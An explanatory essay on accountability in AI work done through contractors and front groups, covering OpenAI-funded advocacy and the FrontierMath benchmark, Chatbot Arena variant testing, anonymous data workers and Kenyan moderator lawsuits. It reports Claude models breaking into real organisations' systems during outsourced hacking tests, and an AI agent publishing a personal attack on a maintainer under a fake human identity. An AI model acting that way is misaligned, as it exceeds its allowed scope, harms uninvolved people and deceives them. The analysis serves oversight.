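# Accountability for AI testing and influence work done through contractors and front organisations

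## Sponsors, intermediaries and what it means to be accountable

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) do much of their testing and political work through other organisations. They hire specialist firms to attack their models before release, find testers through labour platforms, pay research groups to build the tests that produce published scores, and finance campaigns on AI law. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. An intermediary can weaken that duty. People affected by the work may never learn who paid for it, or they may know every company involved and still find that each one says another is responsible.

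In 2026, during hacking tests, versions of Claude, an AI model from the company Anthropic, broke into the systems of real organisations that had no part in the tests. The tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic had told the model in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was still going on (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

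In the other event, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety groups to endorse a set of proposals on children's use of AI. The San Francisco Standard found that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was paying for the coalition and that the coalition's messages and website did not mention the company, as Gizmodo reported in *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*.

### Sponsors and the bodies that act for them

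A *sponsor* is the company, person or government that pays for a piece of work or directs it. An *intermediary* is any body between the sponsor and the people the work affects. The most common kind is a *contractor*, such as Irregular, which is an independent business that does defined work for a sponsor. A *front organisation* presents itself as independent although a sponsor created it, funds it or directs it. Futurism, in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work*, called the coalition a front group and reported that lawyers working for OpenAI had founded it. A *shell organisation* is a legal entity with little activity of its own that holds money, contracts or a name. Many shells exist for ordinary tax or property reasons, so a lack of activity is at most a reason to investigate further.

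A group that takes corporate money is a front only if it also claims to be independent, to people who might have weighed its message differently had they known about the funding. Many charities and research institutes take corporate money without being fronts, and name the donor in their annual reports.

Sponsors often have good reasons to work through others. Anthropic gives two for its own testing: outside partners offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone, and they assess its models independently. For security, a company with an unrepaired weakness may want few people to know whose system has it. A donor to an unpopular cause may fear harassment. These reasons do not all justify the same amount of secrecy. Privacy is a reason to withhold a donor's name, but a sponsor that wants independent testing has, if anything, a reason to be named, because readers cannot tell how independent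 a tester is unless they know who pays for the work.

### What a test consists of

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) includes several methods under the term, among them red-teaming and benchmarks. In *red-teaming*, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models.

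Claude was attempting a *capture-the-flag test*, an exercise borrowed from the training of human security experts. The tester hides a piece of information (the flag) on a practice machine, and the model has to break in and retrieve it by any method it can find. The test should run in a *test environment*, computers and a network that the testers intend to isolate from real systems. If the isolation is incomplete, a model told to attack a fictional company could attack a real one.

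How much anyone can find out afterwards depends on transcripts and non-disclosure agreements. A *transcript* is the record of what the model read, wrote and did during a run. Anthropic discovered the break-ins by searching the records of 141,006 runs, and the two victims it had reached by the time of its announcement had noticed nothing. A *non-disclosure agreement* (NDA) is a contract that forbids a party to reveal stated information. It may protect a trade secret or details of an unrepaired security hole, but the same clause may also stop a contractor from telling someone harmed by the work who its client was.

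### Hidden sponsors and divided control

The coalition's sponsor was hidden. In the hacking tests, the sponsor and the contractor are both publicly known, but it is unclear which of them should have made sure that the environment had no path to the internet. These problems need different remedies, though people tend to group them together under the word "transparency". Naming the funder at the foot of a letter solves the problem of a hidden sponsor. Where control is divided and the names are already public, a record of who had agreed to do what is needed instead.

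A hidden sponsor and divided responsibility can also occur together. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, examined an incident involving OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent offered a change to a widely used programming library, and a volunteer maintainer turned it down. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer under an invented human identity. For more than a week nobody could identify the person operating the agent, who was in effect a hidden sponsor. Finding the operator would still not have settled who was accountable, because the software's developers, the model's supplier and the makers of add-on tools had all contributed, under a licence disclaiming liability.

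Nguyen and colleagues conclude from cases like this that accountability is unachievable in some arrangements until the arrangement itself changes. Their argument is most convincing where the only visible actor is a machine that nobody can sue or punish. It applies less well to contracted testing, because a laboratory and its contractor are both legal persons with money and reputations to lose. But they also observe that every boundary between organisations gives each side an opportunity to blame the other, and this does apply to contracted testing.

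### Bovens: an actor, a forum and consequences

Discussions of what accountability requires usually start with Mark Bovens's article on European government, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens complained that the word had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. He defined accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*, which is a person or body such as a journalist, court, parliament or audit office. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can then ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

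Scholars dispute whether the last element, the possibility of consequences, belongs in the definition, and some would say that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes it because it separates being held to account from merely supplying information, even if nobody ever imposes the consequences. These can include fines, bad publicity or pressure from a third body acting on the forum's findings. Bovens also denies that transparency amounts to accountability, because published information helps a forum but does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it.

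The campaign letter shows how each element of accountability is affected when the forum does not know who the sponsor is. The child-safety groups were a natural forum because the coalition wanted to use their good reputation. Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, read Bovens as allowing almost anyone harmed by blameworthy conduct to demand an explanation. But the groups thought the coalition was the actor, so they formed no relationship with OpenAI, and OpenAI felt no obligation towards people who did not know it was involved.

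Explanation failed next, though less obviously. OpenAI's views on the underlying policy were public. In January, Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy organisation, had announced jointly with the company that both supported a California measure called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. But Bovens's definition requires an account to be given to a specific forum. Even if anyone who looked would have found the announcement, it was addressed to the general public and did not tell these groups who was writing to them. They could ask about the proposals but had no reason to ask what an AI company hoped to gain from them, and they judged the letter as if it came from fellow campaigners.

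Organisations withheld their support only once they learned of OpenAI's role. Futurism reported that at least two then withdrew, and that the director of another, FairPlay for Kids, declined to join. So the groups could have withheld support all along, but they didn't know the fact that would have led them to do so.

Bovens was writing about public bodies, which owe explanations by law. A private company often owes them only where a contract, a statute or its own promise creates the duty. For example, Anthropic and Irregular can hold each other to account as business partners, but an organisation that suffers a break-in during their test has no contract with either.

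### Thompson: the problem of many hands

Bovens's scheme presupposes that the forum can identify the actor. Dennis Thompson had already explained in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) why it often cannot. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government decision that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. He called this "the problem of many hands".

Thompson (2017) returned to the problem in *Designing Responsibility*, using the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, which is close in structure to a contracted AI test that goes wrong. An explosion on a drilling rig killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil. The national commission that investigated traced the blowout to mistakes by BP, by Halliburton, which used a cementing procedure known to be flawed, and by Transocean, which had skipped a certification that might have caught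 the defects. No party was hidden, but the workers on the rig did not know who was in charge when it exploded.

Thompson still holds people responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion, and he rejects most of the usual excuses. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" would excuse every member of the group, leaving nobody responsible. Ignorance is an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for a mistake without having foreseen it, provided they foresaw that mistakes of that kind were likely. By that standard, not knowing about the open connection does not excuse Anthropic or Irregular, because checking that a sealed network is really sealed is an obvious step before a hacking test. Anthropic itself lists such a check among the measures that would have helped.

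Responsibility is also easier to assign for specific decisions than for a whole disaster. No one person caused "the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill", but individuals approved particular shortcuts. Thompson faults the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for using phrases such as "failure of imagination" instead of giving this level of detail. "Misunderstanding" is similarly vague. Anthropic wrote that it was fixing its procedures "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is more than many companies would offer, but this does not identify who was supposed to confirm the network settings. Thompson does not insist on publishing names, but the people redesigning the system need to know who made each decision.

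Even when investigators establish everyone's part, the harm can exceed anything that the individuals did. Thompson proposes appointing overseers in advance, specifically to monitor how the organisations work together and change what is unsafe. If the overseers neglect this job, it is clear who is to blame. They should be independent and well informed, but Thompson admits that these qualities are hard to combine, since the people who know an organisation best usually learned about it from the inside.

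### Four questions to ask of contracted work

A project's funding and direction can come from different parties, who may disagree about both. Build American AI is a US nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that the group's executive director told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four funders of the project and that the corporate funders "all have a say". OpenAI denied donating to the group or being involved in it, and the group's affiliated political committee denied ever receiving money from OpenAI. Without records, outsiders have only these conflicting statements to go on.

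Adan and colleagues distinguish control over a test's design from control over its infrastructure, meaning the computers, data, funding and model access it depends on. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, too few to establish a general rule, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure had at most partial independence. The same distinction clarifies who controlled what in the hacking tests, where an attack required contributions from both companies. Anthropic supplied the model and wrote its instructions. Irregular supplied the environment and, in one test, chose a name for the fictional target that turned out to match a real company's web address.

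*Who must answer? Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes to allocate responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. This is fairer than placing all the responsibility on the last party in the chain, but it lets every party dispute four factors. Statutes that assign duties by role can leave some parties out. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that many firms that make tools for AI agents have no provider's duties under the European Union's AI Act, because they count as providers of neither models nor AI systems. Some of the confusion over who is responsible may also be deliberate, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites research by Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues suggesting that companies may bring many parties into a supply chain as a strategy.

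*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor record-keeping along a supply chain makes it hard to find the point of failure or the party able to repair it. Anyone checking what happened therefore needs the records and the freedom to report on them without undue influence from the company under examination. Preparing for such a check can also uncover incidents. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic found a set that its own search had missed, which revealed a fourth break-in, from January.

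## Undisclosed funding and private arrangements behind AI benchmarks

AI companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and readers trust a score more when someone outside the company made the test. In 2024 OpenAI paid for a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath and then announced a record score on it. Epoch AI, the nonprofit research group that built the benchmark, had not told the public who was paying, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know either. Epoch was a contractor on this project and had agreed not to name its client, but it is not a front organisation as a whole, because most of its money comes from other grants and donations.

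### How FrontierMath's sponsor came to light

A benchmark loses its value once its questions appear in models' training data, since a model can then repeat an answer without working it out. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming-contest problems and none of ten recent ones. To avoid this, Epoch had more than 60 mathematicians write new problems and left nearly all of the problems unpublished. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the answer is a number or other object that a program can check.

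The FrontierMath benchmark was expensive to create. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, and Epoch approached several possible funders for the rest before it reached a deal with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and contributed technical expertise.

Epoch introduced the benchmark in November 2024, when the best models solved under 2% of the problems. The first versions of its paper did not name OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch posted a fifth version of the paper the same day, with a footnote thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". The footnote did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had seen the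 solutions.

Someone who had worked on the problems for Epoch made the matter public in January 2025, in a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. According to the post, many contributors had still not heard about OpenAI's role after the December announcement. They had signed NDAs, which protected the problems from leaking but contained no information about the client. Carina Hong, a mathematician, said that six contributors had not known OpenAI would have exclusive access, according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025).

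Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. He said that the contract had kept Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have made openness with its contributors a non-negotiable term. Epoch criticised itself more strongly in the fuller statement it then published. The contract did require OpenAI's permission before Epoch named the company in public, and Epoch asked before the November launch but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that the sponsor was an AI company, without naming it, and Epoch told only some of them.

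So OpenAI is responsible for the lack of public disclosure, at least from the time Epoch asked, but Epoch was largely responsible for not warning the mathematicians that they were working for the industry. Besiroglu's first account mostly blamed the contract and did not clearly separate the two failures.

### What OpenAI owned and what it could see

OpenAI owned all 300 problems and their answers. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems, including those of OpenAI's competitors, and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else.

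One of the two safeguards was a *held-out set*, meaning problems that the benchmark's makers keep from a model's developer so that they can check its scores. Besiroglu's first reply described this set as though it already existed. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch was still developing it, and Epoch confirmed in its statement that 50 problems were being finalised. Epoch therefore had no finished set to check o3's score against when OpenAI announced it. Glazer said that he believed OpenAI's figure but that Epoch could not yet vouch for it.

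The 50 "held-out" problems were also less protected than the term might suggest, because OpenAI would receive and own the problem statements, and only the solutions would stay with Epoch. A company that has the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them or train its model on similar material, though either takes more effort than copying an answer key.

The other safeguard was only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. A verbal agreement can be binding, but outsiders cannot read its terms, and a court would have to reconstruct them from memory. As Besiroglu described it, the agreement also left a lot uncovered. A developer can improve its score without training on the problems by testing many experimental versions of a model on them and continuing with whichever does best.

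Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about whether it used its access in training o3. Nat McAleese, a researcher at the company, wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". If true, this rules out indirect use of the data as well as direct training on it. The denial is clear and McAleese was in a position to know, but nobody outside the company has had the training records needed to confirm it.

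### What the funding could have affected

The most serious suspicion was that OpenAI's access to the answers had raised o3's score. OpenAI did have this access, but no evidence has emerged that the company misused it. Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful", argued that OpenAI should disclose its arrangements with Epoch and any direct or indirect training on the material. That demand is reasonable, but failing to meet it would not prove that OpenAI cheated.

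Epoch's independent test of o3 in April 2025 seemed at first to support the critics, but it is weak evidence on whether anyone had seen the answers, because its conditions were so different from OpenAI's. Epoch tested the version OpenAI had released and got about 10%, against the 25% of December. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, took the discrepancy as a reason to examine benchmark claims closely. With 290 problems in Epoch's run, the gap is too large to be due to chance alone, but it has ordinary explanations. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI may have given the model more computing time or better supporting software, and that it used an earlier set of 180 problems. Epoch had no part in OpenAI's runs.

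A sponsor might also steer a benchmark towards tasks its own models do well. OpenAI's technical contribution gave it an opportunity to do so, but nobody has shown that it did. The best models scored under 2% on the benchmark, which suggests that OpenAI was not looking for an easy test.

OpenAI's influence over timing is better documented. For about six weeks the public saw FrontierMath as the work of an independent group, and Epoch was allowed to disclose OpenAI's involvement only when the company was about to announce its record score on the benchmark. Whether OpenAI planned this for publicity or was just slow to answer an email, the benchmark gained its reputation before readers had a reason to discount it.

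The clearest harm was that contributors could not give informed consent. Some mathematicians might have refused to write problems for an AI company, asked for more money, or wanted to know whether the company could use their work to improve its models. Like the child-safety groups that OpenAI's coalition approached, they could take the sponsor's identity into account only if they learned it in time. An apology in January could not restore that choice, even if OpenAI had never opened the files.

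### What a held-out set can prove

Suppose that a developer reports a score of 25% and that the model really does solve a quarter of such problems. On a held-out set of 50 it will not always get 12 or 13 right, because some sets happen to suit it better than others. The usual measure of this luck is the standard error. For a true rate *p* and *n* problems it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.25 × 0.75/50) ≈ 0.061,

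or about 6 percentage points. About 95% of results fall within two standard errors of the true rate, which here means between roughly 13% and 37%. A held-out score of 18% would therefore be no evidence of cheating, and only a gap of about 12 points or more would stand out.

A held-out set of this size is large enough to detect gross cheating, but usually not moderate cheating. If access to the answers had raised a model's score from 17% to 25%, its held-out score would fall below the 13% threshold only about one time in four. The developer's own score also has some error, which widens the margin slightly.

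Epoch has since published such comparisons for newer models. By 2026 the benchmark had 290 private problems in its three ordinary tiers and 48 in a harder Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had access to all 290 ordinary problems and the solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 of the Tier 4 problems with their solutions. Epoch withheld both the questions and the solutions for the other 20, which is a stronger safeguard than the one it described in January 2025.

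| Model and problem set | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

The gap in the first row is in the direction that cheating would produce, but it is 10 points, and with sets of these sizes it would need to be about 15 to stand out from chance variation. In Tier 4, OpenAI's models did much better on problems the company had never seen. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting" (tuning a model to particular test questions at the expense of general ability).

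That is fair, but the Tier 4 gaps are wide enough to suggest that the held-out problems may be easier. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems the model solved were held out. These models all attempted the same 48 problems, so their results are much weaker evidence than three independent confirmations. If the held-out problems are easier, the comparison would hide a modest advantage from seeing the others. A better check would be to give both sets to models from companies with no access. If OpenAI's models did better relative to their rivals only on the problems OpenAI has seen, easier questions could not explain it.

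### How Epoch runs and discloses the benchmark now

In its January 2025 statement, Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish the same information. Epoch now discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access on the benchmark's pages, with a link to a conflict-of-interest statement, and again when it reports a new score. It also publishes the code for its tests. The model can run Python programs while it works, must submit its answer as a short program, and can process only a fixed amount of text. Anyone can read full transcripts for the few public problems.

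Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donors of $70,000 or more, nearly all with amounts. The largest listed donation is $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. *Funders* also names commercial clients and their projects but not the amounts they paid, and Epoch may leave out engagements under $30,000. Readers can see that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath but cannot work out how much of Epoch's income comes from OpenAI.

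OpenAI and Epoch have continued to work together openly. In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch repaired 135 problems and dropped 12, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch's funders page lists OpenAI as its partner for this data audit, so the benchmark's sponsor was also involved in its repair. The corrections did not appear to favour OpenAI. All the scores rose, the models kept much the same order, and an Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, took first place with 87% on the ordinary tiers and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

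The earlier dispute was about whether o3's 25.2% score had been obtained honestly, and few people had asked whether the answer key was right. Letting more mathematicians see the problems might have exposed the errors sooner, but it would also have increased the risk of leaks.

On other occasions, Epoch has taken money from a company whose model it was testing. When xAI paid for a test of Grok 4 in 2025, Epoch disclosed the payment next to the result and said it had signed no NDA. It published a Tier 4 score of 2% and noted that connection errors had spoiled 8 of the 48 attempts. Readers can weigh this kind of evidence, though one unflattering score does not prove that payment never matters. FrontierMath's readers had nothing comparable in November 2024.

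Epoch's newer benchmarks have a different ownership arrangement. Epoch alone owns FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved mathematical questions launched in July 2026, and sells access to the programs that check the answers to any buyer. OpenAI is the only buyer so far, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. In a second collection, of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, both the problems and the testing code are public. No model could have memorised the solutions because none existed in August 2026, but this protection will weaken as people solve the problems and publish the proofs.

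Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's questions and answers private but publishing its design, including what it measures and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, an American university admissions test, works this way. They also warn that a private body that builds a benchmark and sells services to the companies it ranks may shape the test to suit its clients. FrontierMath's questions were private in 2024, but its sponsor had access to them.

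### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

A company can gain an advantage on a public leaderboard without funding it or seeing an answer key. Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, has no fixed questions. A visitor types any request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings similar to chess ratings.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena let some companies privately test several unreleased variants of a model and publish only the result they liked. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the months before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. This data shows a company what visitors ask and which answers they prefer.

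The researchers identified the private variants by asking the anonymous models who had made them. Models sometimes answer this incorrectly, so the count of 27 is best read as a close estimate. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. Their affiliation appears on the paper's first page, unlike the name of FrontierMath's funder.

LMArena rejected the charge of unfairness. It said it had published its policy on pre-release testing in 2024, that any company could submit models, and that one company's choice to submit more of them was not unfair to the others. It also said it made no sense to list scores for models the public could not use. These replies address the accusation of secrecy better than the statistical problem, since testing many variants and reporting the best still distorts the score, even if every company is allowed to do it.

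If Meta's 27 variants had all been equally good, each rating would equal the same true value plus some random error from the visitors who happened to vote. A single rating would be right on average, but the higher of two would average about 0.6 standard errors too high, the highest of ten about 1.5, and the highest of 27 about 2.0. If the standard error were 10 rating points, Meta could expect to gain about 20 points just by picking the highest-rated variant. Any one variant has only about a 2% chance of beating its true value by two standard errors, but the chance that at least one of 27 does is 46%.

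LMArena objected to the assumption that the variants are of equal quality, arguing that the basketball player with the league's best three-point record is not an average player who got lucky. This is a good objection to the full figure of two standard errors. Real variants differ, so a company that picks the top one is partly picking a better model. The true inflation therefore lies somewhere between zero and the calculated amount, and it shrinks as more people vote. But luck still contributes whenever the variants are close. A simple remedy is to choose the winner with one batch of votes and publish a rating based only on a fresh batch.

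Choosing among variants can also mislead when a high score isn't due to luck. Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick using the high Arena rating of an experimental version adapted for conversation. The version people could download ranked far lower when LMArena tested it.

Epoch handled repeated attempts differently with the Erdős problems. In the official run, each model had one attempt per problem and a budget of $300, and GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. Epoch then made many more attempts with larger budgets. Across all attempts, including the official run, the model solved 5 problems at least once, and the computing cost came to over $220,000. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the number of attempts behind each solution, counts the failures, and leaves the official score at 3%.

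### Sponsorship and results in drug trials

Two benchmarks are too few to show whether sponsorship tends to change results, but medicine has a much longer record. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an international network that compiles medical evidence, covered 75 papers that had compared drug and medical-device studies by who paid for them. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results for the product's effectiveness 27% more often than other studies (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%) and reached favourable overall conclusions 34% more often (19% to 51%). The data on side effects were too limited to show whether there was a difference.

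The sponsored studies scored no worse on standard quality checks, and they were somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues therefore suspected choices that those checks do not capture, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of a competing drug or leaving disappointing outcomes unpublished. Some of the difference may also have an innocent explanation, since companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work.

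The percentages do not carry over to AI benchmarks, because a drug trial usually tests the sponsor's own product, whereas FrontierMath ranks the sponsor's models alongside competitors' models, which sometimes beat them. But the weak comparison does have a close counterpart in OpenAI's December 2024 chart, which set o3's 25.2% beside a previous best of 2%. OpenAI had produced the higher figure itself, possibly with much more computing time than Epoch had allowed the earlier models. Such a difference would inflate the contrast even if nobody at OpenAI had looked at any of the solutions.

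## Human red-teamers and data workers who are not told the client

The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems eventually found out who their client was, but many people who test and train AI models for a living never do. These *data workers* label images, write prompts, rate chatbot answers or do red-teaming. According to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, employers protect their clients' trade secrets by assigning work without naming the client or explaining what the work is for.

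### From the AI company to the freelancer

An AI company often buys this work from a data vendor, such as the American firms Scale AI and Surge AI. The vendor recruits freelancers through a platform with a different name. Scale owns Remotasks and Outlier, and Surge owns DataAnnotation. The ownership is not secret, and Scale explained in *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) that Remotasks supports its data annotation business. A separate brand does not make a platform a front organisation, because a site that offers paid tasks does not pose as an independent voice. But a freelancer who wants to identify the client must first find out who owns the platform.

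Inc. (2024) reported that Remotasks invited a business owner named Alderson to contribute datasets relevant to small businesses, for up to $700 each, to a project code-named Bulba Ice. The business owners invited did not know who the ultimate client was. On a job like this, the client decides what data it wants and pays the vendor, which knows the client's name and organises the project. The freelancer, who may see only the code name, gets the invitation, instructions and pay from the platform and would complain there first.

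A worker's contract can be with yet another company. The privacy policy in Scale AI's *Scale Main Services Agreement* excludes people who do AI tasks as independent contractors of "Smart Ecosystem, Inc." or its subsidiaries, and refers them to the Remotasks or Outlier policy instead. The unnamed client can also influence whether the freelancer is paid. According to SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, crowdwork platforms pay by the task, and only if the client approves the result.

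Surge similarly takes contracts from AI laboratories and pays freelancers through its subsidiary, which advertises starting wages of $20 an hour, according to TBPN Digest (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic became customers and published research that featured Surge's work. Freelancers can learn from this research who some of Surge's clients are, but not which client ordered the task they are working on.

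The vendor may not know who the worker is either. In AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, a reporter joined a WhatsApp group whose organiser, using a Kenyan phone number, claimed to hold verified Outlier accounts based in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. If someone works on a bought account, the vendor has the wrong name and perhaps the wrong country, so it could not warn or compensate that person.

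Workers have tried to trace the chain of contractors and clients themselves. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reported that the African Content Moderators Union and Personaldata.io, a Swiss nonprofit, mapped the flow of data from 39 African countries to subcontractors, mostly in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and from there to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung.

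### Consent, safety reports and lawsuits

In The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, a doctoral student working through Outlier said the platform had promised a project without nudity or gore. The student then received pornographic audio transcripts. A source giving Scale's side said the company shuts down tasks when someone flags inappropriate content, and that workers may stop if a task makes them uncomfortable. These measures offer some protection, but only after the worker has seen or heard the material.

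This student needed an accurate description of the content, and the client's name would not have helped. The name matters more for other decisions. Without it, the owners in Bulba Ice could not judge whether they were selling their records to a future competitor. Some red-team work is also dual-use, meaning the same material can serve a protective or a harmful purpose. Questions about making poisons could be used to train a model to refuse such questions or to answer them better, and the person writing them can't tell which without knowing who wants them and why.

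Red-teamers also need somewhere to report what they find. If a freelancer discovers that a model gives dangerous instructions and the platform ignores the report, the freelancer does not know which company to warn and cannot check later whether anyone fixed the model. Telling an outsider is risky. DeleteMe, a privacy company that reviewed Outlier's terms, found that workers agree to cover Outlier's legal costs if their work leads to claims, including claims over breaches of confidentiality.

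Freelancers can still sue the vendor. Clarkson Law Firm filed class actions in San Francisco against Scale and its subsidiaries in December 2024 and against Surge in May 2025. Both allege that the companies misclassified employees as independent contractors and so avoided paying minimum wages and overtime. Scale has paid $12.5 million to settle misclassification claims, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, an article by the law firm King & Siegel. A settlement doesn't prove the allegations, but it shows that workers can get money without suing the client.

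Psychological harm is a harder claim to bring against a vendor alone, because the client may have chosen the material. King & Siegel also describe a suit by Outlier workers who said the platform had assigned them to write disturbing prompts, some about violence. DeleteMe's account of the litigation against Scale names one of the projects, Meta's "Flamingo Safety Project", so that client did become known. Outlier's terms for American users send disputes to private arbitration and rule out class actions, so workers have fewer ways to force the public release of documents about a client.

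Vendors have real reasons for discretion. In *Data that Speaks for Itself, Independence that Speaks Volumes*, Surge AI says that it rarely discusses its work publicly "by design", because its role is to help clients build and test their models. A code name can keep an unreleased product from leaking, and it can improve the data, since people who rate two chatbots may favour a brand they like. But raters only need to be kept from knowing which model wrote which answer, and only until they finish rating. A vendor can still describe the content and purpose of the work honestly, and can say what sort of organisation ordered it, as Epoch's contract with OpenAI would have allowed.

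### The Kenyan cases against Meta and Sama

Former Facebook moderators suing in Nairobi know who the client was, so their cases test how much that knowledge helps workers. Hellerstein (2023) reported in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* that they worked for Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company that provided most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa. Sama had also worked for OpenAI, and TIME reported in January 2023 that Sama's Kenyan staff had been paid less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help make ChatGPT less toxic.

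Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022 over working conditions. In March 2023 a group that grew to more than 180 people also sued. They said that Meta and Sama had made them redundant in retaliation for Motaung's case, and that Meta's next contractor, Majorel, had refused to hire them.

In June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya of Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court made an interim ruling in the second group's favour. Ongaya found that Meta determined the work, supervised it with digital tools and used their measurements to calculate each moderator's pay. Sama recruited and trained the moderators and gave them an office. Ongaya therefore called Meta the "principal employer" and Sama its agent, and ordered both to provide psychiatric care until the trial. The judge did not have the outsourcing contract, which would have shown what each company had agreed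 to do. The ruling also mentioned, but did not name, another contractor that Sama said stood between it and Meta.

In two judgments on 20 September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal refused to remove Meta from either case. Meta had argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was a foreign company that did no business in Kenya and had not employed the moderators. In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), the court said these were disputed facts that only a full trial could settle.

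The same three judges decided the other appeal in favour of the companies. In *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (Court of Appeal of Kenya, 2024), they set aside Ongaya's whole ruling, including the order for psychiatric care, because a judge should not make final findings before hearing the evidence. They did not rule out that Meta was the employer, so the moderators can pursue Meta in Kenya, but no finding that Meta employed them is in force. Nothias (2026), in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, reports the finding that Meta was the "true employer" without mentioning that the appeal judges set it aside.

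Sama accepts in court that it employed the moderators, whereas the parties in such disputes usually blame each other. Meta relies on that admission. If the court agrees that Sama was the only employer, the moderators may win and still collect no more than Sama can afford. They have also asked the court to declare their NDAs invalid, which would let them describe the work freely, whichever company is found liable.

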